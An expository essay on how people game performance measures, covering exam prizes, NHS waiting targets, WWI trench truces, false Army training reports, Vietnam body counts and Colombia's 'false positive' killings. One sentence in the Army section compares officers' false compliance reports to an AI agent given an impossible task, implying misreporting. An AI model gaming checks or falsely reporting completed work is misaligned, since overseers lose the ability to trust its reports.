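The charity also set its own test, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than other pupils on the government exam, though the difference was only marginally significant, and about the same on the charity's test. The government papers were nearly all multiple choice, while the charity's test that year mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. On the harder questions in the charity's English test, the prize schools did relatively better on multiple choice, which suggests that teachers had taught pupils never to leave an answer empty. But there were only four of these multiple-choice questions, alongside 70 blanks to fill in.

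Researchers who visited unannounced found that teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to be at work than teachers elsewhere, and observers saw no difference in how they taught. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Headmasters did report more exam preparation in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. When the prizes stopped, the prize schools no longer scored higher on the formula.

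As the multitask model predicts, teachers in the trial put effort into what earned prizes. The model also predicts that this effort comes out of other work, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign of that. Attendance and homework were no worse than in the comparison schools, so teachers seem to have added drill to their existing work. Poorer pupils may even have benefited from coaching that richer ones already had. The trial also does not prove that pupils learned nothing of wider use, because the estimates were imprecise and the difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant.

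Glewwe and colleagues cite a trial in India, by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, that had different results. Bonuses there also raised scores on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding and in subjects that earned no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the country, the tests or the design of the bonus.

### Waiting for treatment in England

In 2000 the English government set a target that by March 2001 no patient would wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. The limit then fell in steps to six months at the end of 2005. The National Health Service (NHS) also began to publish a rating of up to three stars for every hospital and ambulance service. The ratings were based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals got more freedom.

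Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and report that the published figures improved dramatically. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but little depended on meeting this target, and in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

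A health regulator found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, which bunched suspiciously just under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent.

NHS emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the NHS was measuring them. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the limit. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had.

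In the most serious case, a hospital met its target for new appointments at an eye clinic by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the real number was probably higher. The case closely fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because two tasks competed for the same doctors and only one had a target.

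The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

The best evidence on that question comes from a comparison with Scotland, which shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the new regime. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) found that the share of patients in England waiting more than six months fell by about 20 per cent relative to Scotland, the share waiting more than nine months by 35 per cent, and the share waiting more than a year by 60 per cent.

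A regime with weak targets can also produce misleading numbers. Scotland's published figures left out patients whom hospitals had classed as unavailable or of low priority, among others. The patients left out made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting in December 2002. Many of them had waited more than a year, while almost nobody in the published figures had. The researchers found the English improvement whether or not they counted these patients.

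The fall in waits also appeared in hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check its targets. The wait in these records runs from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, so a hospital could not shorten it by temporarily suspending the patient from the list. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used the records to estimate that the English policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, with no fall in emergency admissions. The death rate within 30 days of admission did not rise, and for admissions as a whole it fell by a third of a percentage point.

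The same study found signs of manipulation. When the share of a hospital's waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, its admissions rose by about 0.8 per cent, but suspensions from the list rose by about 2 per cent and permanent removals by about 2.7 per cent. Propper and colleagues think that this was either better management of the lists or too small to affect patients' health overall. That is possible, but death rates among treated patients are a crude test, because they would not show that someone had gone blind waiting for a follow-up appointment, or that a patient removed from the list never got treatment.

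### When a target does more good than harm

Bevan and Hood's findings are compatible with the fall in waiting times, because their most damaging examples mostly concern other targets. Patients awaiting planned treatment objected in large part to the long wait. A hospital that treated someone after eight months instead of sixteen had therefore done much of what the public wanted, even if it acted only to protect its manager's job. By contrast, a high exam mark is worth much less if the pupil has learned only how to take the exam.

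It also matters how easily an agent can produce the number without doing the work. An ambulance service that recorded its own response times could change nine minutes to eight with almost no effort, whereas getting there a minute sooner might take more vehicles and crews. Suspending patients from hospital waiting lists was also easy, and hospitals did it more under pressure, but it could not explain the shorter waits in the discharge records.

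Work that has no target is still at risk. Propper and colleagues suggest that employees shared the aim of shorter waits, that hospitals had years to reorganise because the government announced the limits in advance, and that extra money made reorganisation easier. All three would help a hospital do more instead of taking effort from elsewhere. The eye clinic seems to have met its target by moving appointments from one group of patients to another.

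On this evidence, the target for planned treatment probably did more good than harm, though some of the harm may have fallen on patients the figures didn't cover. The study can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the threat to managers' jobs. The ambulance figures suggest the threat was important, but the threat also gave managers a stronger reason to cheat.

The success may also have depended on whether hospitals could realistically meet the target. According to the Office of Health Economics, the limit fell to 18 weeks in 2008. By June 2024, the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven official waiting-time targets. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) argued for a limited number of targets, based on how much care the service could provide.

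## Obeying orders in appearance: trench truces and compliance reports

An ambulance service that changes nine minutes to eight falsifies its records, but a soldier can mislead his commander without reporting anything false. If he has orders to fire a hundred rounds a day at the enemy trench, he can fire them all over the enemy's heads and truthfully report a hundred rounds. His commander wanted to weaken the enemy, and the number of rounds was only a proxy for that.

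In the First World War, soldiers on both sides of the Western Front obeyed orders only in appearance often enough for the practice to get a name, "live and let live". The main study of it is *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who worked from soldiers' diaries, letters and reminiscences. The political scientist Robert Axelrod based a well-known chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) on this research. He writes that Ashworth found material from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division, and a smaller amount from the French and German armies.

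### What headquarters could see and what the troops did

The British, French and German commands believed that only constant attack would win the war. The Allies also expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted even an equal exchange of deaths as a gain. For a battalion in a quiet sector, an equal exchange meant losing some of its men without moving the front line.

Headquarters could easily tell whether troops had left their trenches and charged in a major battle, but between battles it relied on reports. Yvonne Chiu, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, notes that units could report when they had exchanged fire, for how long, and how much ammunition they had spent. They could also report patrols into no-man's-land, the ground between the trenches. But a senior officer could hardly tell who was shooting to kill.

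The troops therefore kept firing and patrolling but avoided doing harm. They aimed high or fired into no-man's-land. A British account from 1916 describes the German method in one sector as "constant firing and bad shooting". Patrols chose routes where they would not meet the enemy, or pretended not to see him. Gunners shelled the same place, or fired at the same hour every day, so that the men opposite could keep away. One British colonel worked out the German timetable within a day or two and would walk towards a spot under shellfire, knowing that the firing would stop before he got there. Curious German soldiers crawled out just before seven in the evening to watch the shell from the British "evening gun" burst in its usual place.

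Headquarters sometimes asked for physical proof. According to Axelrod, one unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. Enemy wire was better evidence than a written report, but one coil could supply proof of many patrols.

All of this was metric gaming, because the soldiers knew that their fire did no damage. In some sectors the two sides left each other alone and fired very little, which was plain disobedience because it gave headquarters no activity to count.

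### How the truces held

Some of the earliest truces may have grown out of mealtimes. In November 1914, a British non-commissioned officer noticed that the line went quiet when the rations came up after dark, presumably because the Germans were fetching theirs too. Open fraternisation followed at Christmas, and in the next few months soldiers sometimes arranged truces by shouting or signalling. Commanders court-martialled several men and punished whole battalions. Spoken agreements became rare, but unspoken truces continued because officers could not detect them.

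A silent truce depended on each side's ability to hurt the other. In the summer of 1915, one soldier observed that the British could easily shell the road behind the German trenches, which must have been crowded with ration wagons, but that the Germans would then stop British rations in return. Another wrote that his unit seldom used rifle grenades because three came back for every one it fired. Both sides also showed off their skill. German snipers shot at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, which showed the British that the usual misses were deliberate.

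Artillery threatened the truces because gunners far behind the line had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen tried to win over the artillery's forward observers, who directed the guns from the trenches, and greeted new ones with the hope that they would not start trouble. Troop rotation also threatened the truces. About every eight days a battalion changed places with one resting behind it, and the outgoing men explained the local rules to the newcomers.

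Axelrod treats a pair of facing battalions as players in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player chooses between cooperating, here by shooting to miss, and defecting, here by shooting to kill. A battalion's payoff is R if both sides hold back and P if both shoot to kill. It is T if the battalion alone shoots to kill, and S if it alone holds back. Axelrod argues that

T > R > P > S and R > (T + S)/2.

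He justifies the first and last steps of that ranking by arguing that a weaker enemy would be less dangerous in a future battle, so shooting to kill was the better choice in the short run whatever the enemy did. But both battalions preferred quiet to mutual killing, so R was greater than P. The second condition means that steady restraint was also better than taking turns to attack.

If the battalions met only once, each would do best to shoot to kill, but in the trenches they faced each other for long periods. Suppose the daily payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A battalion that breaks a truce gets 5 instead of 3 on the first day. If the enemy then shoots to kill every day, the battalion that broke the truce gets 1 instead of 3 on each later day, which cancels its gain by the second day and leaves it worse off from the third. Restraint is the better choice if both sides expect to stay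 and each believes the other will retaliate. The strategy Axelrod favours, *tit for tat*, cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other player did last.

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, object that the prisoner's dilemma fits the history of the trench truces badly. Soldiers typically retaliated threefold, while tit for tat returns one blow for one. Two players who both used tit for tat would never break a truce, yet breaches were common. The game also doesn't explain why many sectors had no truce at all. Ashworth attributes this largely to the difference between elite units, which mostly kept fighting, and ordinary ones. Axelrod concedes that the theory did not account for the moral feelings that grew up between enemies. In one incident, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet to apologise for a salvo and blamed the Prussian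 artillery.

Axelrod's case for the payoffs is also short, and Northcott and Alexandrova cite other critics who find it unconvincing. If a battalion gained nothing by killing men who were leaving it alone, its best choice was to keep quiet and there was no dilemma. These are good reasons to doubt that the model explains the truces. They matter less for the role of retaliation, which soldiers described in their letters, or for how the troops misled headquarters, which depended on what headquarters could observe.

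### Raids as a harder measure

The commands also ordered raids, in which ten to two hundred men attacked an enemy trench to kill or capture the soldiers in it. A raid produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties among the raiders if it failed. Axelrod argues that soldiers could not fake a raid or arrange one with the enemy, because the two sides could not exchange men or bodies as they could exchange harmless shells.

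Northcott and Alexandrova quote Ashworth's summary of a short story by a man who fought in the trenches. In it, British soldiers ordered to carry out a raid ask the Germans opposite for a volunteer prisoner, offering money and a dog in exchange. The Germans refuse, but hand over the body of a man who has just died, on condition that the British bury him decently. Headquarters receives the body and is satisfied. The story is fiction, but its author clearly understood what it would take to fake a raid.

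Besides checking on the troops, raids left both sides unsure when or where the next attack would come, and made men want revenge for dead friends. Headquarters could also order raids in reply, so the battalions could no longer let a quarrel die down. Chiu describes staged firing as the soldiers' response to closer control, including raids, which suggests that raids didn't end staged firing everywhere. But Ashworth concluded that raids themselves "could not be ritualised". He also gave other causes for the end of truces, including tunnelling under enemy trenches and friction between front-line troops and the rest of their own army.

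The change in behaviour is good evidence that the earlier shelling was substitution. Headquarters still wanted to harm the enemy, but the troops acted differently once it asked for results they could not stage. This does not show that the raids were useful. According to Axelrod, the British command began them to show the French that it was doing its share, and hoped that they would raise morale and inflict more losses on the Germans than the raiders suffered. People have argued ever since about whether they did either. Casualties among a commander's own men are convincing proof of a raid, but poor evidence that it achieved anything. Counts of enemy dead, which later armies used to measure success, were also flawed.

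### How common the truces were

Ashworth estimated from regimental and other archives that truces existed about a quarter of the time. DeSantis reports in *Peace in the Midst of Hell* that many historians think truces were extremely rare or nonexistent after Christmas 1914.

The records make this hard to settle. If a truce worked, the official papers would list shelling and patrols just as they would in an active sector. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier*, an article on a site for political activists, points out that successful evasion leaves little written trace. Official records therefore probably understate the truces. Letters and memoirs may exaggerate them, because a soldier is more likely to write home about an enemy who apologises than about an ordinary day of sniping. A handful of sources also cannot cover everything a division of many thousands of men did during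 the war.

Unit war diaries offer a broader view, but they don't directly measure how common truces were. The World's *WWI soldiers spent less time in trenches than we previously thought* (2016) reports that a study of the diaries, led by the historian Richard Grayson, found that British soldiers were under fire or firing at the enemy on only one day in five. Much of that quiet came from rotation away from the front, and a diary would record a harmless bombardment as fire. Ashworth's estimate of a quarter is rough and could be too high or too low.

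### Training that existed on paper

In peacetime, too, soldiers can meet a requirement only on paper. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) examined how US Army officers certified training they had no time to give. Both are retired officers who worked at the US Army War College, which published their study.

A 2002 Army War College study added up all the training that company commanders had to provide and found that it took 297 days, when only 256 were available. Unless a commander could combine some of the requirements, he could complete at most 86 per cent of them, even if his company did nothing else. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were going through the Army's cycle of preparation for deployment. The companies could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of them.

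A commander in this position could report that he had fallen short, but officers said this was rarely acceptable. To find out what they did instead, Wong and Gerras held discussions with "scores of officers", including captains at two bases in Georgia and Virginia, majors in Kansas, staff in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many began by denying that they had ever made a false report. After about twenty minutes they would start to hint that they had, and once they had admitted to some deception they spoke more freely.

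One captain described a squad of nine men who had to take an online course but had too few computers. The squad's smartest member took the course nine times, once in each man's name, and got nine certificates. A company in a war zone had to give quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. Its officers called the platoons to the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and recorded the training as done. Officers also had to hold regular counselling sessions with their subordinates and sign a form with the dates. Most of these sessions never took place, so officers made up the dates and avoided weekends.

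The people who received such reports often knew they were unreliable. Pentagon staff said that nobody believed the compliance data, and one admitted that he had sent in bad figures himself when he served in a unit. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". They explain it partly by *ethical fading*, in which people stop seeing that a decision has a moral side. The first false signature may trouble an officer, but after hundreds of them signing becomes routine. Phrases like "checking the box" make the moral side easier to overlook, and so does entering a false figure on a form instead of telling a superior in person.

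The discussions are good evidence of how officers produced and justified false reports, but weaker evidence that most officers routinely lie, because Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or check reports against what units had done. A War College study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970.

### The Army's response

Within days, John McHugh, then the Army's civilian head, said some "housecleaning" of the training rules would be useful (Thompson, *Army: Too Many Regulations Lead to Too Many Lies*, 2015). The deputy director of the Army's ethics centre agreed that leaders should be able to say they can meet only 85 per cent of a requirement (Army Times, *Army Secretary McHugh, ethics experts tackle report on officers lying*, 2015). But that November, The Strategy Bridge (2015) complained that there was still no official statement on the study's conclusions.

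The larger changes came in 2018, when a new Army Secretary, Mark Esper, ended set lengths for mandatory training and cut the number of command inspections, according to Army Times' *The Army just dumped a bunch of mandatory training* (2018). Esper told Federal News Network, in *To free up money and time, Army steadily cutting mandatory training*, that training ordered by the Army's headquarters had grown from about five days of a soldier's year in the 1980s to 42.

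In 2025 the Army again shortened its list of mandatory training tasks. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* reports a cut from 24 tasks to 17, while Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025) reports one from 27 to 16. Neither figure shows how many days the change freed, which determines whether a commander can report honestly. Wong and Gerras had returned to the subject in *Still Lying to Ourselves* (2022).

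### Different motives and different remedies

The soldiers in the trenches could have carried out their orders, but they held back because they wanted to live, and some also came to sympathise with the men opposite. The American officers could not have met every requirement, however willing they were.

Officers also lied for reasons other than impossible demands. Some said they had done it for their men, for example so that soldiers could go on leave before finishing their courses. Others were protecting their careers. One described the fear of being the only company commander to report an honest 85 per cent when all the others reported 100. Some false reports concerned serious matters. After a roadside bomb, one captain changed the recorded distance between the explosion and a lieutenant so that nobody would order the lieutenant's evacuation for a possible brain injury while his unit was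 handing over to another.

The difference in motive affects what a stricter check can do. Ordering raids forced men into the fighting they had been avoiding, and many were killed. A stricter check on training would not have given officers more time to complete it. It would only have exposed the shortfall, and officers would have had a stronger reason to hide it if their superiors still insisted on 100 per cent. The same difficulty arises when developers give an AI agent a task that nobody could complete. For the Army, Wong and Gerras therefore recommend that a central authority cut the total number of requirements and that leaders accept honest reports of partial compliance. For minor matters, they suggest replacing officers' signatures with audits or spot checks.

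## Counting enemy dead: Vietnam, Colombia and Ukraine

A commander who doubts his troops' reports of shelling and patrols can demand harder evidence, as the British did with trench raids. One such measure is a count of the enemy dead. But someone has to decide who each dead person was and which unit gets the credit, and a unit that decides this for its own kills can raise its score without weakening the enemy.

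### Vietnam: the one number an officer could move

The United States wanted a stable, independent and non-communist South Vietnam. In an interview on OUPblog, the army officer and historian Gregory Daddis points out that a war of this kind has no front line to show who is winning. American commanders looked for other signs of progress, and the best known was the body count, the number of enemy soldiers their forces reported killing. After a ground fight, the troops counted the enemy soldiers they had killed, and their officers passed the figure up the chain of command to headquarters in Saigon.

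Those officers had good reason to want a high figure. According to Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, they generally held a field command for six or twelve months and wanted to impress the superiors who would write their evaluations. Rebuilding the countryside or winning support for the government took far longer. The body count was the one measure an officer could reliably raise before he left, whether by pursuing the enemy at the expense of political work, ordering unnecessary missions, or counting the same dead twice.

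*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), a study mainly of Colombia, also includes testimony from Vietnam. Many senior officers set "production quotas" of enemy dead for their units. One soldier recalled that men with confirmed kills got three days at the beach. Other rewards included medals, extra beer and light duties at base. Another veteran described a rule of thumb for identifying bodies: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South.

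During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. The guerrillas may have carried off the weapons of dead comrades, and some of the dead may have been porters who had none. But prisoners had little chance to pass their weapons to others, and the division took more than three prisoners for every weapon. Many of the people it killed or captured were probably unarmed, although the figures can't show how many were civilians. Askonas reports that the officials trying to win over the population were furious because the operation undid years of their work. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, got a promotion and a higher command.

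Senior officers knew the count was unreliable. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977), and 61 per cent of them said that units often inflated the count. The survey measured how common they thought the practice was, not how large the errors were.

### What headquarters knew

The totals in Saigon may have been more accurate than the reports behind them. Askonas thinks they were off by no more than 15 to 20 per cent, given what historians now know about North Vietnamese losses. Artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the counted dead, and assessments of those strikes were more cautious than small patrols' counts.

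However, the total can be accurate even when many of the reports are false. If a patrol counts ten dead villagers as guerrillas and an air strike kills ten guerrillas whose bodies nobody finds, the total is exactly right, but it is no use for deciding which officer to promote.

Daddis (2011) argues in *No Sure Victory* that the Army did not measure progress by the body count alone, contrary to common belief. Askonas, who takes most of his details from that book, writes that the American command collected more than 180 metrics. One system rated the government's hold on the countryside hamlet by hamlet, and computers in Saigon processed the results day and night. But nobody knew what to make of so much data, because the command had no strategy clear enough to determine which numbers mattered most. In his interview, Daddis likewise says that when an army can't agree on how well it is doing,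 the meaning of "winning" becomes muddled.

Askonas finds a deeper fault in the strategy of attrition, or wearing the enemy down. The command hoped to reach a "crossover point", after which North Vietnam would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. This plan would have failed even with a perfect body count, because the Americans vastly underestimated the losses North Vietnam would accept, and North Vietnamese forces could limit those losses by refusing to fight. Askonas adds that managers of a campaign to win over villagers can make the same mistake if they only try to push good numbers up and bad numbers down.

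An officer who killed enemy soldiers and reported them honestly was doing what the command had asked, even if this brought victory no closer. But officers substituted the measure for the task when they counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers or sent their men on pointless missions to add a few more bodies. Askonas suggests that the body count would have stayed useful if headquarters had collected it in total secrecy. Officers would then have had no reason to inflate it, but attrition would still have been a losing plan.

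### Colombia: killing people in order to count them

In Colombia, soldiers murdered civilians so they would have bodies to report. The government had been fighting left-wing guerrillas for decades when Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002. He greatly expanded the army and strengthened the rewards for fighting the guerrillas. Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. They usually chose people they knew were not guerrillas, such as petty criminals, homeless people and the mentally ill. These killings, which Colombians call "false positives", had happened before Uribe's presidency but became far more common during it.

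Acemoglu and colleagues report that soldiers received money, time off, medals, training courses and better prospects of promotion. One soldier said that a killing earned his unit fifteen days' leave, and that men tried to "earn" time off as important holidays approached. A sergeant who took part in the murders won a trip to the United States for a course on human rights.

A secret army order of November 2005, Directive 29, set payments for killing or capturing guerrillas. In principle the money was for outside informants, but the order did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. It allowed at most fifteen rewards for top guerrilla leaders but set no limit for the rank and file, whom soldiers could invent far more easily. A unit needed no permission before an operation and could justify a killing with intelligence it produced afterwards.

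The unit that reported a death therefore also benefited from it. Local prosecutors and judges were supposed to check the reports, but many were ineffective or corrupt, and some officers tried to obstruct them. A United Nations investigator cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. The deceptions were often so crude that a competent investigation could have exposed them. Photographs published in the Colombian press showed one body with its boots on the wrong feet and another with its fingers on the trigger of a gun that forensic tests proved nobody had fired.

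### Two kinds of effort

Acemoglu and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks. Here the agent is an officer who can put effort a_T into fighting guerrillas and effort a_F into murdering civilians and disguising them. Leaving out random error, the logarithms of the numbers he kills are

- guerrillas: q_T = a_T
- civilians: q_F = χa_T + a_F

The term χa_T is collateral damage, the civilians who die by accident in real fighting. The army credits the officer with q_T + αq_F, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily he can pass off dead civilians as guerrillas. Good local courts make α smaller. His reward rises with this total at the rate πs, where s is the strength of the army's incentives and π is how much he cares about them, for instance because he hopes for promotion.

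In the simplest case, putting effort into one activity makes the other neither easier nor harder. The officer then chooses

- a_T = πs(1 + αχ)/c_T
- a_F = πsα/c_F

where c_T and c_F measure how fast the cost of each kind of effort rises. Doubling the incentives doubles both. If the courts are so good that α is zero, however, he puts no effort into murder, however strong the incentives are.

The model also helps distinguish murders from accidental deaths. If every dead civilian were collateral damage, an officer in a district with weak courts would get credit for those deaths as well as for the guerrillas, so he would gain more from fighting and do more of it. When the army strengthened its incentives, both guerrilla and civilian deaths should then have risen more in districts with weak courts. If officers were killing civilians on purpose, civilian deaths should still have risen more in those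 districts, but guerrilla deaths need not have. They could even have fallen, because an officer who can get credit for murder may spend less effort on real fighting.

### What happened in 893 municipalities

To test these predictions, Acemoglu and colleagues followed 893 Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010 and treated 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong incentives. Their data on killings came from a Jesuit research centre that gathered press stories and reports from local organisations, especially the clergy. They distrusted the defence ministry's figures, which implied that the state had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, even though there were thought to be only about 15,000.

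These are the averages per municipality per year:

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which soldiers passed off civilians as rebels | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Incidents in which government forces killed real rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Rebels killed in them | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Civilian deaths rose more than ninefold while rebel deaths fell by almost a third. If the civilians had died by accident in real fighting, the two counts should have risen and fallen roughly together. The data contain one such civilian death for nearly sixty dead rebels before 2003, and one for about four in the incentive period. A single bombardment that killed 260 guerrillas in September 2002 accounts for only a quarter of the fall in rebel deaths.

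The comparison over time has limits. Rebel deaths had started to rise before the incentives, partly because peace talks collapsed, and later fell partly because the guerrillas withdrew to remoter areas. The fall is therefore not evidence that soldiers had stopped trying to fight. The withdrawal doesn't support the collateral-damage explanation either, because fighting in thinly populated areas should, if anything, have put fewer civilians at risk.

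For this reason the study relies mainly on comparisons between municipalities. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the weakness of local courts by complaints against judicial staff as a share of all complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999. They also recorded the share of brigades led by colonels. The army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of brigades that only generals had led before. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel leading a brigade had more to gain from good figures than a general did.

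Their regressions compare each municipality with itself over time, remove changes common to the whole country, and control for population, poverty, earlier violence and other differences. In the incentive period, false positives rose significantly more where courts were weaker and where colonels led more of the brigades. Rebel deaths showed no such rise where courts were weaker, though the slightly negative estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. The model predicts this pattern if officers were killing civilians deliberately. The results for civilians hardly changed when the researchers controlled for rebel deaths in the same place and year.

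Places with more colonels may also have had somewhat more rebel deaths in the incentive period. This fits the model, in which an ambitious officer puts more effort into everything that earns him credit. The comparison between strong and weak courts is therefore a better way to distinguish murders from accidental killings.

### How much the estimates explain

The estimated effects are modest. In the main specification, reducing court weakness to its lowest level everywhere would have prevented about 112 of the sample's 1,181 civilian deaths, or 9.5 per cent, and raised rebel deaths by about 1.5 per cent. Replacing every colonel with a general would have prevented about 72 civilian deaths, or 6 per cent, and lowered rebel deaths by about 2 per cent. Neither change, then, would have made the army much less effective at fighting the rebels.

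These figures leave out the effect of the incentives, which applied to the whole country, so the regressions include their average effect in the national trend, along with everything else that changed in those years. The claim that the incentives caused most of the surge depends on its timing, on documents such as Directive 29 and on what soldiers later said.

Acemoglu and colleagues state that even the differences between municipalities "do not correspond to causal effects", because some other change between 2003 and 2008 could have affected the same places. But they give several reasons to take the pattern seriously. Municipalities with weak courts or many colonels were not already diverging from the rest in 2002. The differences disappeared after 2008 even though the share of brigades under colonels kept rising, so colonels were not simply worse at controlling their men.

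The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels. When the researchers allowed each municipality its own trend, the estimate for courts barely changed, but the estimate for colonels shrank by 30 to 50 per cent and was statistically significant in only some versions. Colonels led less than 1 per cent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the data for those years provide little evidence about them.

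Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, served in a brigade under Colonel Peña Forero. Borja said Peña wanted the brigade to top the ranking by kills, set targets, and advised his subordinates on how to claim rewards for murdered civilians. Officers who missed their quota had to leave. When a general took over the brigade, he investigated its remarkable figures and dismissed Borja. The brigade's reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

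In 2008 the press revealed that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government then changed the reward rules, removed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. False positives almost stopped. Rebel deaths also fell steeply, so the fighting may have been declining anyway, but the press and the new prosecutors had made it much harder to pass off a murdered civilian as a guerrilla.

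The incentives don't seem to have improved security as they were meant to. Acemoglu and colleagues found no fall in guerrilla or paramilitary attacks where the incentives should have had most effect, and government attacks on these groups became less common in places with more colonels. The courts in those places also seem to have deteriorated. The researchers are more cautious about this last finding because, in some versions of the analysis, the courts there were already changing differently from those elsewhere in 2002.

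### The court's later count

The study used a deliberately cautious list of 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. A special court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, its Spanish initials), has since found many more. Colombia created it under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, the largest guerrilla group. The court can examine military records, hear former soldiers and search for graves, so it has been able to check individual reports years after the army accepted them.

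JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of the combat deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast reported between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of 796, or 76 per cent, were illegal killings. In Huila, in the south-west, JEP (2023) found that 192 of the 264 combat deaths that several units reported between 2005 and 2008, or 73 per cent, were murders of people who were not fighting. The body count in these units therefore mostly recorded illegal killings rather than success against the guerrillas. The court chose these regions for investigation, so the shares may not apply to the whole army.

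The national total depends on the period and the standard of proof. Infobae's *Álvaro Uribe Vélez acusó a Gustavo Petro y a Iván Cepeda* (2026) reports that in 2021 the court counted 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008, and in April 2026 raised the figure to 7,837 after extending the period to 1990–2016. Uribe rejected the new figure as politically motivated and complained that he was being blamed for years when he did not govern. The longer period does include many of those years, so the increase is not evidence that more people were killed under Uribe than the court had thought.

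By November 2026 the total had reached 7,961 named victims, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*. The court reached this figure by combining 150 databases and more than a thousand reports. Its staff are also reviewing about 21,000 records that include unidentified victims. Infobae's *Casos de “falsos positivos” podrían ser más de 21.000* (2026) quotes the court's warning that these records may contain duplicates, so their number is not a count of people.

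On 19 November 2026 the court identified ten retired generals as among those most responsible for the spread of the killings between 2005 and 2008. In that decision the court counted 2,702 dead between 2002 and 2008, including 856 in 2007, according to Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026). This is far below the earlier figure of 6,402 for the same years, probably because it covers only killings whose circumstances the court has established. Infobae's *JEP ha identificado plenamente a 1.956 víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) describes the same difference between established cases and the wider provisional total.

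The court found that the army had adopted an unofficial policy of treating combat deaths as the main sign of success, and had ranked its units and rewarded high figures with praise, medals and leave. Different local practices then grew into a national pattern, but the court did not find a single criminal organisation run from the top. According to El Espectador, the court's president said that killings increased as guerrilla and paramilitary activity declined. A quota for enemy dead is harder to meet honestly when there are fewer enemies to fight. The newspaper also reported the president as saying that in 2007 there were more than eight victims of false positives for every victim of the FARC's military actions.

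Seven of the generals can now acknowledge their responsibility. The other three, including Mario Montoya, a former army commander, have refused and face adversarial proceedings. The court has not convicted any of them in this case.

Former commanders had already confirmed much of the court's account. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two retired generals publicly admitted that superiors had ordered units to meet quotas of dead. One of them, Carlos Ovidio Saavedra, also one of the seven, described how the army announced which units ranked first and second. The other, Francisco José Ardila, said that the system he had put into practice under Montoya had made the killings much easier.

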